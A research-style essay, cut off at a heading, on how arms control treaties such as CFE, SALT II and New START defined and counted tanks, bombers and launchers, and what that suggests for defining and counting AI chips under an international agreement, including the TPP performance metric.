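# Treaty definitions and counting rules in arms control as models for AI chips

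## What treaty definitions and counting rules do, and how AI hardware is measured

Arms control agreements limit physical objects such as tanks, missile launchers and toxic chemicals. Each agreement has to specify which objects it covers and how to count them. More recently, researchers have proposed agreements on artificial intelligence that would similarly limit the specialised computer chips on which firms train and run AI models. For example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would locate existing AI chips, monitor their use and prohibit large concentrations of them outside monitored facilities. Such an agreement would also have to specify which chips it covers and how to count them.

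Inspectors arriving at a building full of servers would compare the owner's declared list of chips with the hardware in the room. In nuclear inspection, the list is called a book inventory, the hardware is a physical inventory, and the difference between them is "material unaccounted for" (Tulliu and Schmalberger, 2003, *Coming to Terms with Security*, compiled for the United Nations). Both sides must first agree on what belongs on the list. The building may also hold graphics cards in engineers' workstations, a server awaiting repair, and chips whose maker slowed them down to stay under some limit. Even if all of those belong on the list, the inspectors still need a rule for whether two half-speed chips count as one full-speed chip.

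A treaty-limited item is an object that an agreement defines and restricts in number, place or use. The definition determines whether the agreement covers an object, and the counting rule determines how much a covered object adds to a party's total.

The *New START Treaty*, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011 to 2026, applied both a definition and a counting rule to heavy bombers. Under the definition, a bomber came within the limits if its owner had equipped it for nuclear weapons, and left them if the owner converted it to carry only conventional ones. Under the counting rule, each deployed bomber within the limits counted as one warhead toward a maximum of 1,550, whether its crew had a dozen nuclear weapons to load or none.

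A party can reduce its total by changing the aircraft, or by negotiating a generous counting rule and leaving the aircraft as they are. The Federation of American Scientists (2010) pointed out that New START lowered the legal limit on deployed warheads without requiring either country to destroy any, and that it permitted almost as many deployed warheads as the 2002 Moscow Treaty had.

### Four ways of drawing the line

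The simplest definition is a type list, which names the models an agreement covers, regardless of their measured properties. New START's list included the American Minuteman II, Minuteman III and Peacekeeper missiles and the Russian Tu-95MS and Tu-160 bombers. An inspector using a type list only has to recognise the model. Type lists become outdated as new models appear, so New START let either country raise any new kind of strategic arm in a joint commission.

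A parameter threshold defines an item by a measurable property, such as weight, calibre or operations per second. It covers designs that nobody had thought of when negotiators wrote the rule. However, the parties must agree on how to measure the property, and designers can avoid the rule by staying below the threshold. US export controls on AI chips rely mainly on thresholds.

Negotiators can also define an item by its purpose. New START excluded missiles that a country had developed and tested only to intercept objects above the Earth's surface, even though such missiles may have much in common with ballistic ones. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes furthest with its general purpose criterion, which covers any toxic chemical unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Purpose tests remain useful as technology changes, since they apply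 to a new chemical as soon as someone invents it. But inspectors cannot observe intent directly and usually have to infer it from quantities, packaging and paperwork.

An attribution rule counts by assigning a fixed number to every item of a type, whatever the item actually carries. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, START I, from 1991, "associated" each missile with a certain number of warheads, while New START counted the re-entry vehicles (the shells that protect warheads on the way down) actually on each missile. New START kept attribution for bombers. Attribution makes inspection easier. According to Tulliu and Schmalberger, inspectors under START I looked inside a missile's nose only to confirm that it held no more warheads than the number attributed to it. An attribution rule for chips would give every unit of one model the same value, whether it was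 running at full capacity, idle or still in its box.

Most agreements combine these methods, and all the methods produce look-alikes, which are objects that resemble a limited item but lack the feature that makes it limited. One example is an armoured vehicle on a troop carrier's chassis, rebuilt so that it cannot carry an infantry squad. Another would be a chip identical to a restricted one except for a slower connection to other chips.

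### Chips, servers and clusters

An AI chip is a processor specialised for training or running AI models. Most are data-centre versions of the graphics processing unit (GPU); Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) is another design. Chips are usually compared with the H100, a GPU that the American company NVIDIA introduced in 2022. Manufacturers mount several chips in a server, a metal box with its own power supply and ordinary processors; NVIDIA sells H100 servers with four or eight. Operators stack servers in a cabinet called a rack, and network many servers into a cluster that can work on one job. These levels are no longer always distinct. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, for example, fills a whole rack with 72 tightly linked chips and behaves much like one large server.

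Running a neural network mostly consists of multiplying pairs of numbers and adding each result to a running total. Engineers call each of these steps a multiply-accumulate and by convention count it as two operations. A chip's rated speed is the number of operations it could perform each second if all its multiply-accumulate units were busy, usually given in trillions. The chipmaker Qualcomm (2024) explains that this figure generally assumes the highest clock frequency, so speed in ordinary use is lower.

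Speed also depends on the number format. A 16-bit number uses sixteen binary digits and is more precise than an 8-bit or 4-bit number, but the same hardware can do more operations per second with shorter formats. On the H100, halving the length doubles the speed. Developers often convert a finished model to 8 or 4 bits to make it cheaper to run. A figure for operations per second is therefore nearly meaningless in a treaty unless the treaty also specifies the format.

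US regulators deal with this by multiplying the two together. The measure is total processing performance (TPP), and its definition appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The Bureau (BIS) is the Commerce Department office that writes export controls. Its formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

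MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions. The factor of 2 converts multiply-accumulates to operations. The bit length is the length of the longest input to the multiplication. If a chip has several processing units, its TPP is the sum of the TPPs of those units.

The H100 performs 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 495 trillion multiply-accumulates. Its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or more simply 990 × 16, which comes to 15,840. A draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It takes this figure as its unit of computing capacity, the H100-equivalent. (Confusingly, the same digits appear there in a second role. Sixteen H100s together perform 15,840 trillion operations per second, and their combined TPP is 253,440.)

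Anyone reproducing the calculation from a data sheet will probably get it wrong the first time. NVIDIA lists the H100's 16-bit speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second, with an asterisk, and multiplying that by 16 gives 31,664, twice the correct result. According to a footnote in an early data sheet (NVIDIA, 2024), the starred speeds assume sparsity, and speeds without it are half as high. Sparsity is a technique in which developers set some of a model's numbers to zero so that the chip can skip them. Qualcomm (2025) regards the lower, "dense" figure as the hardware's true performance, and the BIS formula uses only dense figures.

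The choice of format often has little effect on the score, because a shorter format's higher speed is multiplied by a smaller bit length. The H100's dense 8-bit speed is 1,979 trillion operations per second, and 1,979 × 8 is 15,832, the same result apart from rounding. When formats give different scores, the rule uses the highest. Otherwise, a seller could choose a format with a lower score. For example, NVIDIA lists the H100 at 67 trillion operations per second for the 64-bit arithmetic that scientists use, which would give it a score of only 4,288, below 4,800, one of the thresholds in the US rule.

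The name "H100" is also inexact, because NVIDIA has sold several products under it. This table gives speeds in trillions of 16-bit operations per second, and the last two columns are calculated from the first.

| Version | Listed speed, with sparsity | Dense speed | TPP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 SXM | 1,979 | 989.5 | 15,832 |
| H100 NVL | 1,671 | 835.5 | 13,368 |
| H100 PCIe (early data sheet) | 1,600 | 800 | 12,800 |

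The slowest of the three has about a fifth less capacity than the fastest. A type list with the single entry "H100" would still treat them all the same, whereas a threshold of 15,000 would separate them.

TPP leaves out two properties that affect how much work a chip gets done. One is memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between the processor and its memory. The H100 SXM can perform 990 trillion operations per second but move only 3.35 trillion bytes, so it must perform about 295 operations on each byte it fetches or spend part of its time waiting. Many AI tasks involve fewer operations per byte. The US government's latest rule on sales to China, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), limits memory bandwidth as well as TPP. The other property is utilization, the share of time the processor is busy. Two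 comparable processors would have the same TPP even if one were busy 90% of the time and the other 45%, but the Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Measuring NPU Performance*, an industry article on small AI processors, points out that the busier one can do the work of two of the other.

The other omission is the links between chips. Large models do not fit on one chip. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, which at 16 bits each occupy 350 billion bytes, more than the memory of four H100s. The chips must therefore exchange results constantly, and they can work as one machine only if that exchange is fast enough. NVIDIA's own link between the GPUs in a server carries 900 billion bytes per second for each H100, compared with 128 billion for the standard connection that ordinary computer parts use. Between servers, operators use a separate network such as InfiniBand.

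### How chips differ from tanks and missiles

The CFE Treaty of 1990 limited conventional forces in Europe to 40,000 battle tanks, 60,000 armoured combat vehicles, 40,000 artillery pieces, 13,600 combat aircraft and 4,000 attack helicopters, according to the Dutch treaty series Tractatenblad (2001). These ceilings add up to 157,600 objects, nearly all of them large, hard to hide and held by armies. AI chips, by contrast, are small enough to carry and made commercially, and private companies buy most of them. Scher and colleagues put the price of sixteen H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, or roughly $31,000 each.

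Chips also go out of date faster than armour. NVIDIA cites benchmarks from April 2026 in which its newer B200 generated text at about $0.02 per million tokens (word fragments), compared with $0.09 for the H100. The two chips ran different software, which may account for some of the gap. A tank that was worth limiting in 1990 was usually still worth limiting in 1995, but it is much less clear that a chip threshold would still be useful after five years.

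For counting, the most important difference between chips and tanks is that chips are used in aggregate. A single tank is a weapon, while frontier AI development takes thousands of chips like the H100. An agreement on chips therefore depends heavily on how it sums them and which chips it treats as belonging together, which tank negotiators could mostly ignore. Chips are easier to handle in some respects, because manufacturers publish specifications and every unit of a model is nominally the same. Scher and colleagues also note that the supply chain is concentrated enough to make tracking new production plausible.

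### What precedents can establish

Six kinds of evidence can help show which arms control techniques would carry over to AI chips. The texts and inspection records of past treaties show what states accepted and what they argued about, but they leave out violations that nobody detected. The records of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate export controls, show how officials keep a technical list up to date, but those lists cover only sales abroad, not what a country keeps at home. US export thresholds for computers between 1992 and 2006 are the closest technological precedent. Chipmakers' conduct since 2022 shows how firms respond to a numerical limit that threatens their sales, but a state hiding a stockpile may act differently. Hardware measurements can show where a metric goes wrong, but only for the chips and tasks tested. The draft AI treaties have no track record,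 so a reader can only check them for gaps.

A broader objection is that weapons treaties may offer few lessons for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. The critics it cites object that AI is a general-purpose technology, that private actors play a large part in developing it, and that it is hard to detect and changes quickly. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without close similarity, since it also helps to learn that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. This seems right for definitions in particular, because designers who build to just below a threshold do so mostly because of the threshold and the incentive, and only partly because of what they are building.

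*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows "challenge inspections" of suspect sites but that no state has ever used them, so nobody knows how well they would work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the nuclear non-proliferation regime took decades to build and still has significant gaps, which also limits the comparison with AI chips.

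Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more optimistic, with conditions. He found no known major failures in the strongest nuclear verification systems, though an earlier system that concentrated on declared facilities repeatedly missed undeclared ones. He argues that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying rules on AI chips would be no worse than those that nuclear arms control managed. He assumes in estimating inspection costs that the rules cover only data centres, and he adds in a footnote that commodity chips must not offer a loophole. Whether they would offer one depends partly on the hardware and partly on how the agreement defines an AI chip.

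## How the CFE Treaty defined tanks and other conventional weapons

Sixteen NATO countries and the six remaining members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, signed the CFE Treaty in Paris on 19 November 1990, after twenty months of negotiation. The treaty set overall ceilings on weapons between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains and allowed each group half, so each could keep 20,000 tanks there. Each group had to destroy or convert whatever it held above its half, but vehicles outside the treaty's definitions did not count, so their owners could keep them.

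### The battle tank, clause by clause

The *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (official text, UK Foreign Office, 1993) defines a battle tank in two layers. The first describes a self-propelled armoured fighting vehicle with heavy firepower, high cross-country mobility and a high level of self-protection. Its firepower must come mainly from a high-velocity gun that fires directly at armoured targets, and carrying troops must not be its primary purpose. This layer defines the tank by function, without numbers, so two countries could disagree about whether a given vehicle's mobility was "high".

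The second layer of the definition sets numerical thresholds. A battle tank runs on tracks, weighs at least 16.5 tonnes unladen and has a gun of at least 75 mm calibre that can rotate 360 degrees. The main battle tanks of 1990 easily exceeded these thresholds (a T-72 weighs over 40 tonnes and has a 125 mm gun), so the numbers mattered for lighter or less heavily armed vehicles that were harder to classify.

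| Vehicle | What it lacks | Where the treaty put it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PT-76, a Soviet amphibious light tank with a 76 mm gun | Weight | Heavy armament combat vehicle |
| SU-100 and JPK-90, tank destroyers with the gun fixed in the hull | Full traverse | Heavy armament combat vehicle |
| AMX-10RC, a French wheeled vehicle with a 105 mm gun | Tracks and weight | Heavy armament combat vehicle |
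| BMP-2, a Soviet infantry carrier with a 30 mm cannon | Calibre, weight and function | Armoured infantry fighting vehicle |

The treaty defines "unladen" weight as excluding ammunition, fuel, oil, spare parts, tools, removable snorkels, the crew and their kit, and removable reactive armour (bolt-on explosive blocks that disrupt incoming warheads). Without this rule, the same vehicle could count as a tank when loaded but not when unloaded. The rule leaves designers a small loophole, because mass moved from the hull into removable reactive armour no longer counts towards the 16.5 tonnes.

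The requirement for tracks would have excluded the Centauro, which the negotiators knew Italy was developing and which had a tank's gun and weight but ran on wheels. The definition's final sentence counts any wheeled vehicle "entering into service" as a battle tank if it meets all the other criteria. According to the State Department analysis that accompanied the White House's *Letter of Transmittal* (1991), the negotiators added this sentence because they had agreed to count the Centauro. They worded it generally so that it would also cover later wheeled tanks from any country.

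According to the same analysis, the functional description takes precedence over the numerical criteria, and the drafters indented the numerical paragraph beneath it to make that clear. They were thinking of future weapons. If a country fielded a vehicle that did a tank's job with a smaller but more capable gun, below 75 mm, the other parties could take the matter to the Joint Consultative Group, a standing commission of all the parties in Vienna. They would have good grounds to argue that the vehicle was a tank by function. The Group could then change the numbers to include it, but only by consensus, so the country that built the vehicle could block the change.

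### The categories around the tank

A vehicle that narrowly fails to meet the definition of a tank usually falls into the armoured combat vehicle category, which covers self-propelled vehicles with armour and cross-country capability. The category has three subcategories. An armoured personnel carrier transports an infantry squad and, as a rule, has a weapon of less than 20 mm. An armoured infantry fighting vehicle also transports a squad, but it has a cannon of at least 20 mm and normally lets the troops fire from inside. A heavy armament combat vehicle has a direct-fire gun of at least 75 mm, weighs at least 6 tonnes and does not fit any of the other definitions.

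The last subcategory, heavy armament combat vehicles, covers vehicles that fall short of the tank definition. Its gun threshold is the same 75 mm, and its weight threshold is low enough to include almost anything that can carry such a gun. Each group could have 20,000 tanks but only 1,500 heavy armament combat vehicles, so an army had little to gain from designing a tank to fall just short of the definition, because it would count toward a much smaller limit.

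The definitions still leave a gap. A scout vehicle with a 30 mm cannon and no room for a squad meets the general description of an armoured combat vehicle but fits none of the three subcategories. The negotiators apparently thought such vehicles were not important enough in a surprise attack to justify a fourth.

The treaty defines artillery more simply, as guns, howitzers, mortars and multiple rocket launchers with a calibre of 100 mm or more. This includes the 120 mm mortar but excludes the common 81 mm infantry mortar. As with tanks, a further clause covers future weapons, so any future large-calibre direct-fire gun that is also effective at indirect fire counts as artillery. The clause was a compromise, because it left out a Soviet 100 mm anti-tank gun already in service. That gun could fire indirectly, but the negotiators accepted that it was too inaccurate in that role to count.

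The two sides disagreed about how to define combat aircraft. According to a history on the website of the Federation of American Scientists, NATO wanted to define them by capability, so that anything able to fly and deliver munitions would count. The Eastern states wanted to define them by mission, which would have excluded defensive interceptors and combat aircraft that they used as trainers. NATO largely won. The treaty covers aircraft "armed and equipped to engage targets", along with reconnaissance and electronic-warfare versions of the same models, and excludes only primary trainers. But the Soviet Union had also reassigned 500 land-based aircraft to naval units, and it got most of what it wanted on that issue. A separate political declaration allowed each country up to 400 land-based naval combat aircraft outside the treaty's count, and each group of countries up to 430 in total.

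### Named models and look-alikes

An inspector in a vehicle park needs something quicker to use than the definitions in Article II, so the treaty lists existing types in a separate document. The *Protocol on Existing Types of Conventional Armaments and Equipment*, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, names the tanks in service in 1990, from the Second World War T-34 to the M-1 and the T-80, and does the same for the other categories. Under a rule that follows each list, all models and versions of a listed type count as that type, so a country could not take a T-72 out of the count by giving it a new engine and a new name.

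Each country supplied technical data and photographs of its equipment. For a tank, the data were the name, the calibre of the main gun and the unladen weight. For a combat aircraft, the data were only the name, so aircraft could be recognised only from the list and the photographs. The protocol required black-and-white photographs measuring 13 by 18 centimetres, with the object filling at least 80% of the frame in one direction and a gauge marked in half-metres beside it.

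The type lists record what the definitions cover but do not limit it. The counting rule applies to all tanks "as defined in Article II", listed or not. When a new type or version enters service, the country that owns it must notify the other parties and send data and photographs, and the parties must begin updating the list within 60 days. The update is not a treaty amendment, so no parliament has to ratify it. If a country fails to notify the others, they can demand an explanation in the Joint Consultative Group. If the explanation does not satisfy them, they can take only whatever action the treaty or international law allows, according to the State Department analysis.

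The rule on versions has one large exception. Armies build many special vehicles on the chassis of a troop carrier, including command posts, radio vehicles, repair vehicles and missile carriers. The protocol lists these separately as look-alikes, which do not count towards any ceiling. To qualify, a vehicle must have no cannon or gun of 20 mm or more, and its maker or owner must have built or modified it so that it cannot carry an infantry squad. The American M113, for example, counts when it is a troop carrier. An M113 with an 81 mm mortar is a look-alike, and the mortar does not count either because it is below 100 mm. An M113 with a 107 mm mortar is also a look-alike, but the mortar counts as artillery.

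From outside, a look-alike may be indistinguishable from the real thing, so the protocol requires photographs of its interior. The *Provisions of the Protocol on Inspection* also allow inspectors to have the doors or hatches opened to look inside, but they may not enter, and the host may cover sensitive equipment.

The protocol includes instructions for converting one type of counted carrier, the Soviet MT-LB, into an uncounted look-alike. The owner removes the squad seating on the left-hand side and welds ammunition racks to the wall and floor at a minimum of six points. The engine, armour and tracks do not change. This is the weakest point in the armoured vehicle definitions, because a few hours in a workshop remove a vehicle from the count, and a cutting torch could presumably reverse the conversion. A comparable provision for helicopters let the parties exempt up to 100 Soviet Mi-24R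 and Mi-24K attack helicopters fitted out for reconnaissance, artillery spotting or chemical sampling. Any above 100 counted whatever their equipment.

### What Article III left out

Once an object meets a definition, Article III counts it if it is inside the area, with seven exceptions.

| Not counted | Limits on the exception |
| --- | --- |
| In manufacture or factory testing | None in numbers |
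| Used only for research and development | None in numbers |
| In historical collections | None in numbers |
| Decommissioned and awaiting disposal | At most eight sites, and 1% of holdings or 250 items, whichever is greater |
| Awaiting export | Kept away from declared military sites, or at no more than ten of them and clearly separate |
| With internal security forces | Armoured combat vehicles and multi-purpose attack helicopters only, with at most 1,000 infantry fighting vehicles per country |
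| In transit through the area | Seven days |

Exceptions without a numerical limit must be consistent with the country's "normal practices". In an example from the State Department's commentary, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces as *Article III*, a country that had kept about 50 tanks for research before 1990 and then claimed 500 could be in breach. But a country has to explain an unusually high number only if another party asks, and only after reporting it in more than two successive annual exchanges, so it could hold the extra tanks for a couple of years before having to explain them.

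Excluding weapons from the count also affects inspections. The commentary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article IX* points out that sites holding decommissioned weapons are not "objects of verification" because those weapons do not count. The number of these objects determines how many inspections a country has to accept.

A stored tank counted towards the overall ceiling of 20,000 tanks but not towards the limit of 16,500 in active units. To qualify as stored, it had to be in a designated site with a continuous fence at least 1.5 metres high and no more than three gates. A tank kept anywhere else counted as active, so the stricter limit applied by default. The owner could remove up to 10% of the items in each category, or ten items if that was fewer, for maintenance without notice. Other removals required 42 days' notice, and the items had to be returned within another 42 days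 unless they were going for industrial rebuilding. These storage rules are the part of the CFE Treaty closest to a requirement to keep AI chips in monitored facilities.

### What counted as destroyed

The treaty lists the parts of each weapon that must arrive together at the reduction site, so that a country eliminating a tank could not present a stripped hull and keep the gun. For a tank, the Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reduction of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* lists the hull, the turret and the main gun with its breech and mountings. For a combat aircraft it requires only the fuselage, and for an attack helicopter, the fuselage with the area where the transmission is mounted. The owner could keep everything else, including engines, radios and small machine guns.

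The protocol specified several ways to dispose of a tank. Workers could cut it up, which required severing the gun tube within 100 mm of the breech ring and cutting sections out of the hull around the drive apertures. They could instead drop a heavy steel ball on it until the hull had cracked in three places and the turret in one. Each country could also convert some tanks into vehicles such as bulldozers, cranes and fire engines. The limit was 750 tanks or 5.7% of the country's permitted level, whichever was less, though every country could convert at least 150. These rules amount to a second definition of a tank, based on its essential parts, which mattered because it determined what components could be reused.

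### Equipment moved beyond the Urals

Watson (2020) cites more than 70,000 weapons destroyed and more than 5,000 on-site inspections. By those measures, the treaty was one of the most productive arms control agreements ever made, though it could have led to the destruction of many more weapons.

The treaty's area ended at the Urals. A country had to eliminate only the amount by which its holdings in that area exceeded its permitted level, based on its holdings at signature or at entry into force, whichever were greater. Equipment that left the area before the treaty was signed on 19 November 1990 did not count. The holdings below come from a table by the researcher Jane Sharp that the Federation of American Scientists reproduces. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

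| Soviet holdings west of the Urals | 1 July 1988 | 18 November 1990 | Fall | Fall in per cent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tanks | 41,580 | 20,694 | 20,886 | 50 |
| Artillery | 42,400 | 13,828 | 28,572 | 67 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 57,800 | 29,348 | 28,452 | 49 |
| Total | 141,780 | 63,870 | 77,910 | 55 |

The Soviet Union's permitted level was 13,150 tanks. To reach it, the Soviet Union would have had to eliminate 28,430 tanks from its 1988 holdings, but only 7,544 from its holdings on the eve of signature. The Heritage Foundation's *Moscow's Actions Jeopardize Conventional Arms Control* (1990), a hostile but contemporary source, reported that NATO had expected the Soviet Union to destroy about 80,000 major items. An estimate on the Federation of American Scientists' website put the number to be destroyed by the whole Warsaw Pact at a little over 34,600 by the time of signature.

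Only some of the equipment in the table's last columns was moved east. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Destruction Commitments East of the Urals*, the Soviet Union moved more than 50,000 items beyond the mountains in 1990. This was legal because no state had yet signed the treaty. The loophole came from the treaty's geographic area and a baseline date that everyone knew in advance. The definitions played no part in it, since a T-72 in Siberia met every clause of the tank definition but did not count because it was outside the area.

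The other parties got partial compensation. In its *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991), the Soviet Union promised to destroy or convert at least 6,000 tanks, 1,500 armoured combat vehicles and 7,000 artillery pieces beyond the Urals by the end of 1995. These 14,500 items were less than 30% of what it had moved there, and the pledge was political, with no right of inspection. Russia inherited the pledge and fell behind. Six weeks before the deadline, General Dmitri Kharchenko told the Joint Consultative Group that the work was too expensive to finish on time and that weather and neglect had made the equipment useless anyway. In 1996 the parties accepted a new deadline of 2000, and Russia agreed to let experts examine the equipment before scrapping it.

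Western governments were slow to believe the Soviet figures. They first suspected a discrepancy of 20,000 to 40,000 items, and in January 1991 US intelligence reduced its estimate to 2,000 to 3,000. The estimates varied this much even though satellites were watching large vehicles in a region that NATO had studied for forty years.

### Tanks in the navy

The second dispute concerned equipment that had not moved. When the parties exchanged data at signature, the Soviet Union left out more than 6,000 items because of which forces held them. It had transferred three motorised rifle divisions to the naval infantry and coastal defence forces, and it maintained that the treaty did not apply to those forces, to the Strategic Rocket Forces (which guarded and operated its land-based nuclear missiles) or to civil defence units. In February 1991 it gave way on some smaller organisations but still excluded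 almost 5,500 items.

The Soviet position fit the text poorly. Article III counts everything inside the area unless an exception applies, and it has no exception for naval infantry. The American commentary put the burden of proof on the country claiming an exception. But the negotiators had just agreed not to count hundreds of land-based naval aircraft, which may have made the claim for naval tanks seem less outlandish in Moscow. Marshal Dmitriy Yazov, the defence minister, told the American negotiator James Woolsey that such equipment belonged in a future treaty on naval forces. Woolsey replied that the United States would accept this "over my dead body!" The Bush administration then refused to send the treaty to the Senate.

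The parties settled in Vienna on 14 June 1991 without either side having to give up its interpretation. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, the Soviet Union could leave its naval infantry and coastal defence equipment where it was, but had to make extra reductions equal to what those forces had held at signature. That came to 3,738 items: 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured combat vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces. The Strategic Rocket Forces could hold up to 1,701 personnel carriers, and these did not count because they were treated as internal security equipment. The Soviet Union also accepted that in future, land-based equipment in the limited categories would count "irrespective of assignment" unless the treaty or an associated statement exempted it.

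The bargain was less strict than it looks. Half of the 933 tanks and half of the artillery could leave the area while the Soviet Union destroyed an equal number of other items further east. Another 753 of the items, a fifth of the whole package, were MT-LB armoured vehicles that could be removed from the count through the seat-and-rack conversion.

This loophole came from one party's attempt to add to the exclusions after signing. The definitions held up well, since nobody disputed that the vehicles were tanks and personnel carriers. But the text signed in November 1990 did not explicitly state that the vehicles counted regardless of ownership, and obtaining that statement took seven months and a separate international agreement.

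### Smaller disputes

Few disputes over look-alikes became public, and those that did concerned reporting. American officials complained for years that Armenia had apparently not declared all its look-alikes built on the MT-LBu, a relative of the MT-LB. This gap did come from the definition, which lets an army hold any number of look-alikes. Other countries therefore have to rely on declarations and a brief look through an open hatch to know that a reported look-alike is not a working troop carrier.

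The treaty assumed that each government controlled the weapons on its territory. After the Soviet collapse and the war between Armenia and Azerbaijan, this was no longer true everywhere, and no drafting could have solved that problem. In a 1997 statement in the Dutch government's treaty database, Armenia referred to "unaccounted-for and uncontrolled" treaty-limited equipment.

The treaty's geographic area caused another dispute. The treaty set separate limits for the northern and southern edges of Europe, known as the flanks, to prevent a build-up there. After the Soviet Union broke up, Russia was limited to 700 tanks, 1,280 artillery pieces and 580 armoured combat vehicles in active units across two military districts. In 1993 its defence minister, Pavel Grachev, demanded that Russia be allowed another 400 tanks, 820 artillery pieces and 2,420 armoured combat vehicles. The parties responded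 in 1996 by removing several Russian districts and one Ukrainian district from the flank zone. This made Russia's limits easier to meet without changing the definition of any weapon.

### Suspension and withdrawal

Withdrawal was the only remedy in the treaty's text for circumvention by means the drafters had not foreseen. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, a country could leave with 150 days' notice if another party built up weapons of the types the treaty limited, but outside its scope, to a level that threatened the balance in Europe. Russia eventually left for other reasons.

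The ceilings applied to two groups of countries, defined by the alliances of 1990. The State Department saw an advantage in limits that would survive changes in alliance membership, and Poland's tanks did continue to count in the eastern group after Poland joined NATO in 1999. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* therefore calls it false to argue that enlargement could push NATO over its limits, because the limits never applied to NATO as such. This is legally correct, but the totals no longer measured the balance they were meant to preserve. The Baltic states, which joined NATO in 2004, were not parties to the treaty.

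An adapted treaty, signed in 1999, was meant to account for the end of the two blocs. NATO members refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its forces from Georgia and Moldova, and Russia did not complete the withdrawal. Russia suspended its implementation of the original treaty on 12 December 2007, and the UK Ministry of Defence (2015) noted that Russian data were still unavailable. Wilcox (2020), in *The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe and Russian foreign and security policy*, dates Russia's withdrawal in practice to 2015. He acknowledges Russia's complaints about NATO but attributes the break ultimately to Moscow's wish to dominate its neighbours, increasingly by using its armed forces there. Russia formally withdrew on 7 November 2023, and the NATO members in the treaty announced the same day that they would suspend it.

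None of these disputes was about a weapon just below a treaty threshold, such as a 16-tonne tank or a 74 mm gun. This is only weak evidence that parameter thresholds are hard to evade. In the early 1990s armies were shrinking, a new tank took a decade or more to develop, and a country that wanted to keep more of its existing tanks could do so much more cheaply by moving them out of the treaty's area by rail. The published record also comes mostly from the American side. It does show that a party with a strong incentive to avoid the limits first tried to use the rules on where weapons were, when they were counted and who held them, and did so before the treaty entered into force.

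## How the START treaties counted launchers, bombers and warheads

CFE inspectors could count tanks directly. American and Soviet negotiators seeking to limit long-range nuclear weapons cared most about warheads, which sit under a missile's nose cone inside a silo or a submarine. Satellites could photograph the silos, submarines and bombers, but Pifer (2010) notes in *New START* that even by 2010 they could not count the warheads inside a missile. The earlier treaties therefore counted bombers and launchers (the silos, submarine tubes and vehicles that fire missiles) and used counting rules for warheads.

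### Telling similar weapons apart in SALT II

SALT II, which Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed in Vienna in June 1979, limited each side to a combined total of 2,400 launchers and heavy bombers, and to 2,250 from 1981. Neither country ratified it, though according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation both kept to its terms until 1986. In the *Statement of Data on the Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), the United States declared 1,054 launchers for land-based missiles, 656 for submarine-launched missiles and 573 heavy bombers. These total 2,283, so it would have had to give up 33 to meet the 2,250 limit. The American figures do not include a warhead count.

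SALT II set a separate limit for launchers of missiles with MIRVs, which are several warheads that one missile can send to different targets. Because the other side could not see which kind of missile was inside a closed silo, the SALT II treaty text (1979) counted launchers by type. Once a country had tested a launcher with a MIRV missile, every launcher of that type counted as a MIRV launcher, except those for tests and training. A missile type became a MIRV type once it had flown with two or more independently targeted warheads, even if it had also flown with one. Each side tracked the other's test flights by radar, as Baker notes, so an observed test could determine how hundreds of closed silos were counted. At two Soviet missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, the parties simply agreed to count every launcher as a MIRV launcher.

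Aircraft were harder to count, because air forces use the same airframe for bombers, tankers and patrol planes. SALT II exempted an aircraft of a heavy bomber type only if it had "functionally related observable differences", meaning visible features that indicate whether the aircraft can do a heavy bomber's job. The other side had to be able to check these features by satellite or other remote means. Missing bomb-bay doors might have qualified, but a different coat of paint would not have. The Soviet Union was using 31 Myasishchev bombers as tankers, and it agreed to give them such differences within six months of the treaty's entry into force.

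The rule was looser for existing heavy bombers that might carry long-range cruise missiles. To show that a B-52 did not carry them, the United States needed only an externally visible difference from the B-52s that did, even one that did not affect what the aircraft could do. The Tupolev-142, the Soviet anti-submarine relative of the Tupolev-95 bomber, did not need any distinguishing feature because the parties declared it a separate type in its existing configuration.

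Two weapons did not fit these methods well. One was a new Soviet bomber that NATO called Backfire. The two sides disagreed about whether it was a heavy bomber, according to a negotiating history on the Federation of American Scientists website, and the treaty's list of heavy bombers does not include it. The other was the cruise missile. According to the foreword to a monograph by Huisken, nobody could reliably work out a cruise missile's range or warhead from its appearance, its test flights or the aircraft or ship carrying it. SALT II again relied on testing, so once a cruise missile had flown more than 600 km, all missiles of its type counted as long-range. A country that stopped each test flight at 590 km could presumably have kept a longer-range missile out of the category, although the treaty defined range as the distance the missile could cover before running out of fuel.

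### A fixed number for every type in START I

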